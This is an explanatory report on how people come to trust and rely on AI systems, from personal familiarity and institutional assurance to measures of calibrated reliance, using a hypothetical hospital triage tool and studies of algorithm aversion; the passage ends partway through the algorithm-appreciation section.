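# Trust in AI Systems: Personal Familiarity and Institutional Assurance

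## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and what can that trust rest on?

Researchers in psychology, engineering, sociology, philosophy and law study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). They ask when people let a computer system affect something that matters to them, such as a diagnosis or a loan, and whether those people are right to do so. Definitions of AI vary. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, applies the term to any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model for tasks that usually require human intelligence.

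People have two kinds of grounds for trusting an AI system. One is personal familiarity, which comes from using the system and seeing how well it serves them. The other is institutional assurance, which comes from third parties and rules. A certification body may have formally stated that the system meets a standard. An auditor may have examined the system, or the company behind it, against set criteria. A regulator may be able to impose fines, and a court may make somebody pay for harm. Most people who depend on an AI system have some of both kinds of grounds, but in very unequal amounts.

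A hypothetical hospital illustrates this inequality. Its emergency department uses an AI triage tool that suggests how urgent a case is, based on the patient's age, vital signs and complaint. The nurse at the front desk uses the tool on every shift and sees hundreds of its suggestions a month. The patient on a trolley in the corridor never sees the screen and may not know the tool exists, although it affects how long they wait. The manager who bought the tool has never triaged anyone and based her decision on a certificate, a validation study and a contract. The company that built the tool is its provider, and the hospital, which uses it on patients, is its deployer.

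The patient's position is common. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) describes a product whose consequences people experience repeatedly without having seen it or knowing when they are using it. Carson and colleagues remark that few people would trust a food or a financial investment on those terms.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

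The standard definition of trust comes from management research and predates concern with AI. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do a particular thing that matters to the trusting party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Someone who is vulnerable has something to lose, so trust is a readiness to take a risk, and a person can have that readiness before acting on it.

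Under this definition, cooperation and predictability can both exist without trust. An employee may cooperate smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is entirely predictable, but his staff become less willing to bring it.

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted the concept to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Following the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they hold that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Here trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, lack of time, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine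 on can all affect whether trust leads to reliance.

The two definitions differ slightly. A "willingness" is closer to an intention than to an attitude, and Lee and See warn that treating trust as an intention mixes its effects with those of workload and other factors. *Trust and Institutions* (Bachmann and Inkpen, 2007) defines trust as a decision, which is even further from an attitude. The choice of definition matters mostly for measurement, since questionnaires measure attitudes and usage logs record decisions. The definitions have enough in common for this report to define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to a person, an organisation or a system because one expects it to do what one needs. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trust.

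The triage desk shows that trust, reliance and trustworthiness can vary independently. On a crowded Saturday night, the nurse accepts every suggestion the tool makes. She does not trust it, because last month it ranked a man with chest pain too low. But she relies on it, since she has eleven people waiting and no time to assess each one from scratch. A manager who looked only at that night's log would mistake her reliance for trust. A colleague trusts the tool but seldom uses it, because logging in takes four minutes. Suppose the provider sent out an update on Monday that made the tool worse at judging small children. The tool would be less trustworthy, but neither nurse's trust or reliance would have changed.

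Evidence from outside hospitals is consistent with this. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. Everett and colleagues also distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system safer and more accurate, but users judge it by the cues available to them, some of which are unrelated to safety or accuracy.

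Trust in a system is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust", and they give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. The behavioural counterpart of calibrated trust is appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance.

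Calibration in this sense requires more than the right overall level of trust. Lee and See add "resolution", how much trust varies with capability, and "specificity", how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a nurse trusts the triage tool with adult injuries but checks it on infants, her trust has functional specificity. If she is also warier after Monday's update until she has seen how the new version behaves, her trust has temporal specificity. Both are hard without information, and measuring how well trust matches reliability is a separate problem. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue that safety alone will not produce calibrated trust, because people who do not understand a perfectly safe system will either accept it blindly or reject it wholesale.

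### What people judge when they decide to trust

Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of earlier proposals to three qualities that a trusting person looks for in the other party. *Ability* is the set of skills that gives the party influence in a specific domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is how much the party wants to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor does with a protégé. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A company consistently devoted to profit at all costs has principles, but few of its customers would count that as integrity.

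The three qualities can vary independently, and a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. A highly skilled mentor with a fine reputation may still feel no attachment to the junior employee who is wondering whether to confess a mistake, and a kind mentor without skill may do real damage. People also differ in how ready they are to trust others. Mayer and colleagues call this trait propensity to trust, and it matters most when people know nothing yet about the other party.

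Their account of how trust develops helps to distinguish familiarity from assurance. They suggest that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties before they have had many dealings of their own, and that benevolence matters more later, because it shows only through repeated interaction. These are hypotheses about people in organisations, and they do not fully apply to software. Haritz and colleagues note that ability translates fairly well into functionality and reliability, but that benevolence and integrity are a poor fit for something that is not an agent.

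Lee and See offer grounds for trust that suit a machine better. *Performance* is how reliably and predictably the automation behaves, now and in the past. *Process* is how it works, meaning whether its algorithms are appropriate to the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers developed it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. These grounds roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, but purpose concerns the goodwill of the designers rather than that of the machine.

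In the hospital, the nurse and the manager have different evidence on the three grounds. The nurse has plenty about performance, at least for patients whose outcomes she later hears about, but almost none about process. The manager has documents on process and purpose, and a summary of performance measured elsewhere. Drawing on earlier studies, Lee and See observe that trust tends to be volatile when it rests on a single basis and can be quite stable when it rests on several. By that reasoning, a few bad suggestions in one week could undo the nurse's trust more quickly than the manager's. Whether the manager's steadier trust is a good thing would depend on whether the bad suggestions were chance or a sign of a real fault.

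People care about more than performance, even in machines. Everett and colleagues point out that autonomous weapons could be more efficient than soldiers on the battlefield, yet people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

The accounts so far concern a person weighing another party, but people often depend on technology without weighing anything. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000) provides terms for this in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, which separates three ways of holding expectations. Familiarity is the unavoidable background of known things in which people live. Confidence is an expectation that people hold without considering any alternative, such as that politicians will try to avoid war or that a car will not suddenly leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. Trust requires a choice to accept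 a risk that people could avoid by giving up an advantage. A buyer decides whether to take a used car, and parents decide whether to leave a babysitter alone in the flat.

When confidence fails, people blame something outside themselves, but when trust fails they also regret their own choice. Luhmann adds that a decision involves trust only if the possible damage may exceed the advantage sought, since otherwise it is a simple calculation. Confidence may turn into trust when people can avoid the relationship, or think they can. Elections turn political confidence into trust to some extent by giving people a choice. A visit to the doctor involves trust if the patient sees it as a risky choice, and confidence if the patient sees it as unavoidable dependence on the medical system.

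By this standard the manager trusts in the full sense, because she could have bought another product, or none, and she will regret the purchase if it goes wrong. The patient in the corridor has, at most, confidence in the hospital. If a notice offered triage by a nurse alone, the patient would have to choose, and that confidence would become trust or distrust. The nurse's position is mixed, because the hospital requires her to use the tool but she can override any single suggestion. She therefore chooses case by case, though after a year of routine she may no longer notice that she is choosing.

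In Luhmann's sense, the nurse is familiar with the tool as soon as it has become part of her ordinary surroundings, even if she thinks it useless. Personal familiarity, by contrast, gives her grounds for trust only to the extent that her experience is evidence of how well the tool works. The two are easy to confuse, because a tool she is used to can feel like one she has seen work well.

### Institutions as a source of trust and as its object

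*Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism* (Möllering, 2005) describes three sources of the expectations on which trust depends. The American sociologist Lynne Zucker identified them in her 1986 history of the United States economy between 1840 and 1920. Process-based trust comes from past or expected dealings between particular parties, either at first hand or through reputation, and does not extend beyond that relationship. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as shared family background or ethnicity. Institutional-based trust comes from formal structures such as professional membership, bureaucracy, banking and legal regulation. Zucker argued that institutions became more and more necessary over the period.

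The nurse's trust is process-based, and so is that of a new colleague who takes her word for it. The manager's is institutional. There is some evidence that similarity also affects trust in software. In experiments that Lee and See review, people accepted software more readily when its manner resembled their own personality, even though its manner did not indicate whether its advice was good. Dominant users liked a program that told them what they should definitely do, and submissive users preferred one that suggested what they might perhaps do.

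Institution-based trust predates computers. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Bachmann and Inkpen insist that this is different from trusting an institution. In institution-based trast, a person trusts another party because of an institution. If the manager trusts the triage tool because a certification body has approved it, her trust in the tool is institution-based. Her trust in the certification body is separate, because its object is the institution itself.

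Bachmann and Inkpen use contract law to explain the mechanism. The law aligns what two firms expect of each other, and does this best in the background, when both sides are only vaguely aware that sanctions exist. If one of them has to sue, the law has already failed in its main purpose, because the dispute will be slow and expensive and will probably end the relationship. The hospital's contract with the provider should work the same way, benefiting the manager mostly through what the provider does to avoid being sued.

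As Möllering reads Zucker, institutions produce trust mainly by supplying shared rules and meanings, so that each side knows what the other takes for granted, and only secondarily through enforcement by a third party. Doctors, patients and courts have had a long time to settle what everyone may expect of a physician. An AI triage tool can be certified before people share such an understanding of it, and two readers may then have quite different ideas of what the certificate guarantees.

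The two meanings of institutional trust are distinct, but Möllering argues that an institution can be a source of trust only for somebody who trusts the institution itself. If the manager thinks a certifying body is corrupt, its certificate gives her no reason to trust the tool. This leads to a regress that the sociologist Susan Shapiro described in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). The guardians of trust are themselves trustees, so someone has to guard them, and each new layer of control is one more thing to trust. Luhmann was less worried, because he thought people need to trust only that a system's controls work, not the whole impenetrable system. Möllering thinks the regress starts only if people answer every doubt with another control, and that in practice they stop at some point because the system seems to work.

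He is probably right about what people do. The manager will not audit the auditor of the certification body. But she may stop asking more because she runs out of time and patience than because the last guarantee she looked at was strong, so Shapiro's problem remains even if few people worry about it.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers hold that it is a mistake to speak of trusting an AI system, because people trust other people but merely rely on tools. *Keep trusting!* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) rejects this conclusion but sets out the argument for it. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy. On this view they are not *un*trustworthy either, because neither word applies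 to them, just as no colour applies to a number. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the objection in more detail. Ryan finds up to five elements in one person's trust in another to do something: confidence that the other will do it, a belief that the other is competent, vulnerability, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about the other's motive. AI can satisfy the first three. A user can have confidence in a self-driving car, think it competent, and be vulnerable to its failures. But the car cannot betray anyone, and it has no motive. AI fully meets the conditions of "rational" accounts of trust, which leave out betrayal and motive and treat trust as a prediction. Ryan argues that these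 accounts describe reliance rather than trust.

The objection has unexpected support in a definition of trust that AI research has widely borrowed. Mayer and colleagues limited the definition to cases where the trusting person perceives the other party as acting with volition, a condition that AI research often omits. Because the condition depends on perception, the definition can still cover an AI system if its user sees it as acting with volition. Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The study shows how people talk, but not whether they are mistaken, and Everett and colleagues do not claim that it does.

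Other replies defend the concept itself. Ferrario and co-authors, whose account Zanotti and colleagues discuss, distinguish trust from mere reliance by whether the user still monitors the system. A physician at first relies on a medical AI while updating her beliefs about its performance. She begins to trust it when she stops collecting information and simply relies on it. The account doesn't refer to motives, and it fits the nurse's experience with the triage tool rather well. It also means that her trust begins when she stops checking the tool, and whether that is good depends on how much she had learned by then.

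Zanotti and colleagues object that such accounts leave out the values that go into a system. They propose treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core, and using the notion of trust in AI for the ethically relevant side of design and use. With the triage tool, for example, somebody had to decide how many false alarms are worth one emergency caught in time, and that decision can't be derived from an accuracy figure.

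Most of the practical dispute disappears on a closer reading of the European expert group's text, which named three things that people trust when they trust AI: the technology, the designers and organisations behind its development and use, and the wider socio-technical systems around it. Ryan disputes only the first and calls the other two important. His deeper worry is that calling a machine trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it. Both sides can therefore accept that trust in a tool is partly trust in those who make and run it. Suppose the triage tool ranks a feverish child too low. The software has not betrayed the parents, but the hospital may have if it knew that the tool did badly with children and said nothing, and so may the provider if it had found the fault in testing and left it out of the documents. We can readily judge a company or a hospital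 by its benevolence and integrity, though these terms fit software badly.

Trust in an AI system can rest only partly on the provider's good intentions, because they do not make a model accurate. A conscientious provider can ship a poor triage tool, and an excellent one can come from a company that nobody at the hospital likes.

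## How can we tell whether trust matches reliability?

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels at which trust can match reliability. When comparing whole systems, a nurse should trust a more accurate triage tool more than a less accurate one. When judging single suggestions, she should follow the tool when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. She can succeed at one level and fail at the other. For example, she may know that this year's tool is more accurate than last year's but not know which of today's suggestions are wrong.

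### Trusting better systems more

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers and found that researchers usually test calibration by giving people systems of high or low reliability and comparing how trustworthy the systems seem. One experiment used systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Researchers call trust calibrated if it is higher for the more reliable systems.

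Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this test is only relative. Suppose one tool is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but people expect them to be right 95% and 85% of the time. These people would pass the test because they ranked the tools correctly, even though they overestimate the better tool by 5 points and the worse one by 25.

Some studies instead vary a system's reliability and measure trust sensitivity, or how closely each person's trust follows the changes. Merritt and colleagues, who used this measure, warned that very sensitive people might be overreacting. For example, a nurse who abandons the tool when its accuracy slips from 90% to 88% is highly sensitive but poorly calibrated.

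A third approach compares behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment described in the review, Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images and gave them credit for speed and accuracy. Participants could inspect each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid. Because the researchers knew the aid's reliability, they could work out how many images a person ought to delegate. In one illustration, delegating 18 images would count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This standard has the advantage of being absolute, but it measures reliance rather than trust, and somebody who delegates 18 images may just want less work.

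### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For single suggestions, the obvious score is how often a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this score mixes good judgement with coincidence. A nurse who would have given the right answer anyway gets credit for "following" a tool that merely agreed with her. They therefore have people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. They propose two measures, each running from 0 to 1:

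- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps her own answer, out of all cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both leave out the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If the nurse's initial judgment, the tool's advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the tool or on herself.

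Suppose the nurse has to say whether each of 100 patients needs a doctor within the hour, and a senior doctor later establishes the right answer. The nurse alone is right in 70 cases and the tool in 80. She keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with her.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the nurse does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | Keeps the shared answer | 56 |
| Only the tool | 24 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
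| Only the nurse | 14 | Holds out in 7 | 7 |
| Neither | 6 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 81 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 7/14, or 0.50. Her final score is 81, compared with 70 if she had worked alone and 80 if she had always followed the tool. Compared with always following the tool, she lost six cases by keeping a wrong answer when the tool was right and gained seven by keeping a right answer when the tool was wrong.

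Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The nurse meets that standard, but she would have failed if she had kept to her own judgment in six cases instead of seven. This result is fragile because it depends on one patient in a hundred. The two measures are more useful because they show where she could improve.

Perfect scores on both measures would bring her to 94, but few people could achieve that. Some of an AI's errors are systematic and follow a pattern that users can learn, such as a weakness with small children. Others are random, and even a skilled user can't identify them. Schemmer and colleagues note that if all the errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) adds that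 somebody who could always recognise the AI's mistakes would hardly need its help.

The two-step procedure may also affect what it measures. Spillner and colleagues found that people who decided before seeing the AI's suggestion accepted more of its wrong suggestions than people who saw it immediately. A nurse's scores in a two-step test may therefore not reflect how she behaves at the desk, where the suggestion is on the screen from the start.

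### Skill and leaning

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, those who were wrong at first switched to right advice 30% of the time (a relative AI reliance of 0.30), and those who were right at first resisted wrong advice 72% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 0.72). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants seem to have resisted it mainly because they tended to resist advice of either kind.

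Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to disagreements between a person and an AI. The hit rate, H, is how often the person switches to correct advice, which is the same as relative AI reliance. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often she switches to incorrect advice, which is one minus relative self-reliance. Skill at telling the two apart is

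d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A person who switches equally often to right and wrong advice has a d′ of zero. Her general leaning is −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]. It is negative if she tends to accept advice and positive if she tends to reject it, whatever the quality of the advice.

The nurse in the example has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50. Her d′ is therefore about 0.67, which means she has some skill, and her leaning is about −0.34, which means she leans towards acceptance. The hotel-review participants who received no explanations had almost no skill, with a d′ of about 0.04 when calculated from their average rates.

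Becoming more accepting of the tool would affect the nurse's results differently from becoming better at judging it. If she only became more accepting, she might switch correctly in 21 of the 24 cases but hold out in only 4 of the 14. The first measure would rise and the second would fall, leaving her score at 81. If she learned where the tool goes wrong, she might switch correctly in 20 cases and hold out in 10, raising her score to 86.

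Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and criminal rearrest. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong. These rates imply that the average person in these studies had modest skill at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones (a d′ of about 0.43) and a strong reluctance to change their mind (a leaning of about +0.63). The same reluctance that kept people from adopting right answers probably also accounts for much of their success in rejecting wrong ones.

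Whether a leaning is harmful depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In one of the datasets, the AI was right about 87% of hotel reviews and people alone about 51%, which is close to chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that these people would have gained just by accepting more advice. In another dataset, on book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their leaning was already close to neutral, and only much better discrimination would have helped them substantially.

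This distinction matters when judging anything meant to improve reliance, such as explanations of the AI's answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, as would happen if people became more inclined to accept the AI's advice.

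### When is it reasonable not to check?

So far the nurse has had only the tool's suggestion and her own judgement to go on. Often she could also check the suggestion, for instance by taking a second set of vital signs. Checking takes time, and if the tool is reliable enough, checking every case is not worth that time.

Let p be the probability that the tool is right on this kind of case, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of a check that catches every error. If she relies on the tool without checking, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If she checks, she pays c. Unchecked reliance is therefore reasonable when

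(1 − p) × L < c.

Suppose that, for minor injuries, an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes of staff time and a check takes 5 minutes. At p = 0.95, the expected loss from relying is 10 minutes, so she should check. At p = 0.98, it is 4 minutes, so she should rely. The expected loss equals the time a check takes at p = 0.975. Where an error could kill someone, the loss L is far larger, and almost no realistic reliability would justify skipping a five-minute check.

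The value of p has to be the tool's reliability on the case in front of her. If the tool is right for 98% of adults and 95% of infants, and the costs are the same, she should rely on it for adults and check it for infants. An overall figure of 97.5% would not show this difference. She also needs a sound estimate of p, and she may have to use the tool many times to get one.

Real checks catch only some fraction q of the errors, so a check is worth making when q × (1 − p) × L is greater than c. At p = 0.95, a check that catches 40% of errors saves 4 minutes on average and takes 5. The nurse should then skip it, although the tool is no more reliable than before. Skipping a weak check may be reasonable, but that does not make the tool safe, and the hospital may do better to find a stronger check or stop using the tool for those cases.

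Checking can also do harm, because a suspicious user may change something that was right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, therefore treats checking as a signal detection task in which the errors are the signal. How strict a user should be depends on how much harm a missed error or a false alarm would do. Users over-rely on AI when their standard is too lenient for those stakes, and are reflexively suspicious when it is too strict.

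People seem to weigh the stakes roughly this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI when it helped them avoid sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when it judged the sentiment of a tweet.

The threshold also means that accepting a wrong suggestion does not by itself show that a nurse trusted the tool too much. If the tool is right 98% of the time, a nurse who never checks its suggestions for a hundred minor injuries will accept about two wrong ones and lose 400 minutes as a result. Checking them all would have taken 500 minutes. Both errors count as over-reliance under the usual definition, even though she lost less time by not checking.

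### What people say and what they do

Researchers and companies often measure trust with questionnaires, which are much easier to collect than records of who was right before and after seeing advice. Spillner and colleagues tested how well questionnaire answers match behaviour. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Afterwards, the participants completed a questionnaire about their trust in the AI.

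Stated trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, and the same correlation with how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing. Each correlation accounts for about 6% of the variation between people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a stronger correlation, 0.425, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations. That accounts for about 18% of the variation, which still leaves most of the difference in how often people followed the AI unexplained by their answers.

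Behavioural measures are also flawed. Spillner and colleagues point out that a person who often agrees with an AI may simply have similar intuitions, and not trust it at all. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* stresses that neither ratings nor usage logs show whether anybody noticed an error.

The results in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) seem at first to conflict with these weak correlations. In the paper's preliminary study, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed conditions from symptoms, all with advice from a simulated AI. Each participant worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often participants switched to the AI's answer on the next problem where they disagreed with it.

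These figures are not comparable with 0.25. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all participants' decisions in each setting, grouped them by trust rating, and correlated the ratings with each group's average switch rate. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. If people switch in 30% of cases at a trust rating of 3 and in 60% at a rating of 8, the averages can correlate strongly with trust, but a rating of 8 still leaves a single decision hard to predict. The participants also rated their trust just before each decision, after seeing how the AI had performed, whereas Spillner's participants gave one rating at the end and received no feedback. Stated trust may therefore help predict a group's average behavior, or changes from one moment to the next, and still be a poor guide to how one nurse differs from another.

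When the doctors trusted the AI more, they accepted more of both its correct and its wrong diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Their trust therefore seemed to reflect a general tendency to accept the AI's advice more than an ability to tell when it was right.

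### How the baseline decides who over-trusts

Even with complete records of behaviour, researchers can disagree about whether somebody over-relies. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three competing ways of classifying the same decisions. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, in which accepting any AI error counts as over-reliance. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. If a person starts out wrong and switches to a correct AI's answer, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

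The choice has a large effect on the nurse's figures. The traditional view counts the six cases in which both she and the tool were wrong, so she accepted 13 of its 20 wrong suggestions, an over-reliance rate of 65%. Schemmer and colleagues exclude those six cases because she would have got them wrong anyway, which lowers the rate to 50%. Her under-reliance rate is 7.5% on the traditional view (six rejections out of 80 correct suggestions) and 25% on theirs (six out of 24).

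*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition can contradict itself. Suppose another nurse, with the same 100 patients, switches to the tool's answer in 20 of the 24 cases where only the tool is right, and keeps her own answer in only 2 of the 14 where only she is right. She scores 78, above the 70 she would score alone but below the tool's 80. She would have done better by always following the tool, so she seems to under-rely on it. Yet 12 of her 16 avoidable mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

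One approach is to define reliance as how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and to compare it with what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information. Any shortfall can then be split into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom, and one from following it in the wrong cases.

Whether the first nurse relied on the tool too much or too little depends on what she could have known from the patients' details. She followed the tool in 25 of 38 disagreements. If the details were enough to show who was right every time, a rational person would have followed it in 24 and scored 94. Someone who followed it 25 times but chose the best cases would have scored 93, so only one point of the nurse's 13-point shortfall came from how often she followed the tool, and twelve came from choosing the wrong cases. If the details gave no clue at all, a rational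 person would have followed the tool in all 38 disagreements. The nurse would then have relied on it too little, and her one-point advantage over the tool would have been luck.

Baselines and thresholds matter even more when software makes the judgement. For *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates, at each step of a conversation, how much the user trusts it and how trustworthy it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the software labels the user as over-trusting or under-trusting and displays a warning. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 recorded steps.

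All fifteen sessions began with the label "under-trust", before anyone had used the chatbot. The developers had set the chatbot's initial trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. Users' initial trust, calculated from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746. If the developers had set the initial trustworthiness at 0.50, every user's trust would have exceeded it.

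The choice of threshold mattered just as much. Ding and colleagues recalculated the labels from the same records and found that a threshold of 0.02 would flag 94.4% of the steps as miscalibrated, while a threshold of 0.30 would flag 9.0%. They had used thresholds between 0.06 and 0.08, with the lowest for legal tasks because they considered those the riskiest. The legal sessions still triggered the fewest flags because the gaps there were smaller.

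The study by Ding and colleagues shows how a system can report a miscalibration that its own settings created. They recommend that the next version start from evidence about the kind of task at hand, or give no verdict until it has enough evidence. The study had fifteen participants, and a hidden observer supplied the evidence about the chatbot's trustworthiness, so it cannot establish how users in general behave, and Ding and colleagues do not use it for that.

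## How does using an AI tool build or destroy trust in it?

A nurse has expectations of a triage tool before it makes its first suggestion, and she revises them as she works with it. In a 2015 review of research on automation, Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as how busy the nurse is and how confident she feels about the patient. Learned trust comes from what she knows about this particular tool. She starts with some, based on the tool's reputation, its certificate or her experience with similar products, and the rest develops as she sees how it performs.

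Hoff and Bashir wrote before chatbots were common, but their distinction between initial and later trust helps explain why experiments seem to disagree. Some measured people's reactions before they had seen an algorithm work, and others afterwards.

People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, so it is hard to tell how much of their trust comes from using it. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national surveys whose researchers think that everyday encounters with generative AI may make people more willing to accept medical AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 US adults and found that those with more experience of generative AI rated AI advisers as more competent. But they also rated a human nurse as more competent, so the pattern may have little to do with what they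 had learned about AI. To find out how using a tool affects trust, researchers have to control what people see the tool do.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

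In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to see forecasts by the model, by a person (usually themselves), by both, or by neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the true outcomes. All participants then chose whether the model or the person would make the forecasts that determined their bonus pay.

The human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's in the student task, and 90 to 97% more in the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four studies, this was true even of those who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Watching the human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

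Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The larger airline study suggests that experience had not made people's beliefs about the model less accurate. Participants in that study estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| Forecaster | Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | Expected by people who had seen both sets | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
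| Model | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

People who had seen the forecasts still expected far too much, but they were much closer to the truth. They still expected the model to get nearly twice as many states right as they would themselves. Yet they made worse choices, betting on the model less often than people who had not seen its forecasts. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

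One possible reason is that people see a machine's mistakes as more permanent than a person's. Participants thought humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but the studies did not test whether this belief caused the aversion.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported what looked like the opposite result. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that this was the average of other people's guesses, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's guesses. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged the guesses.

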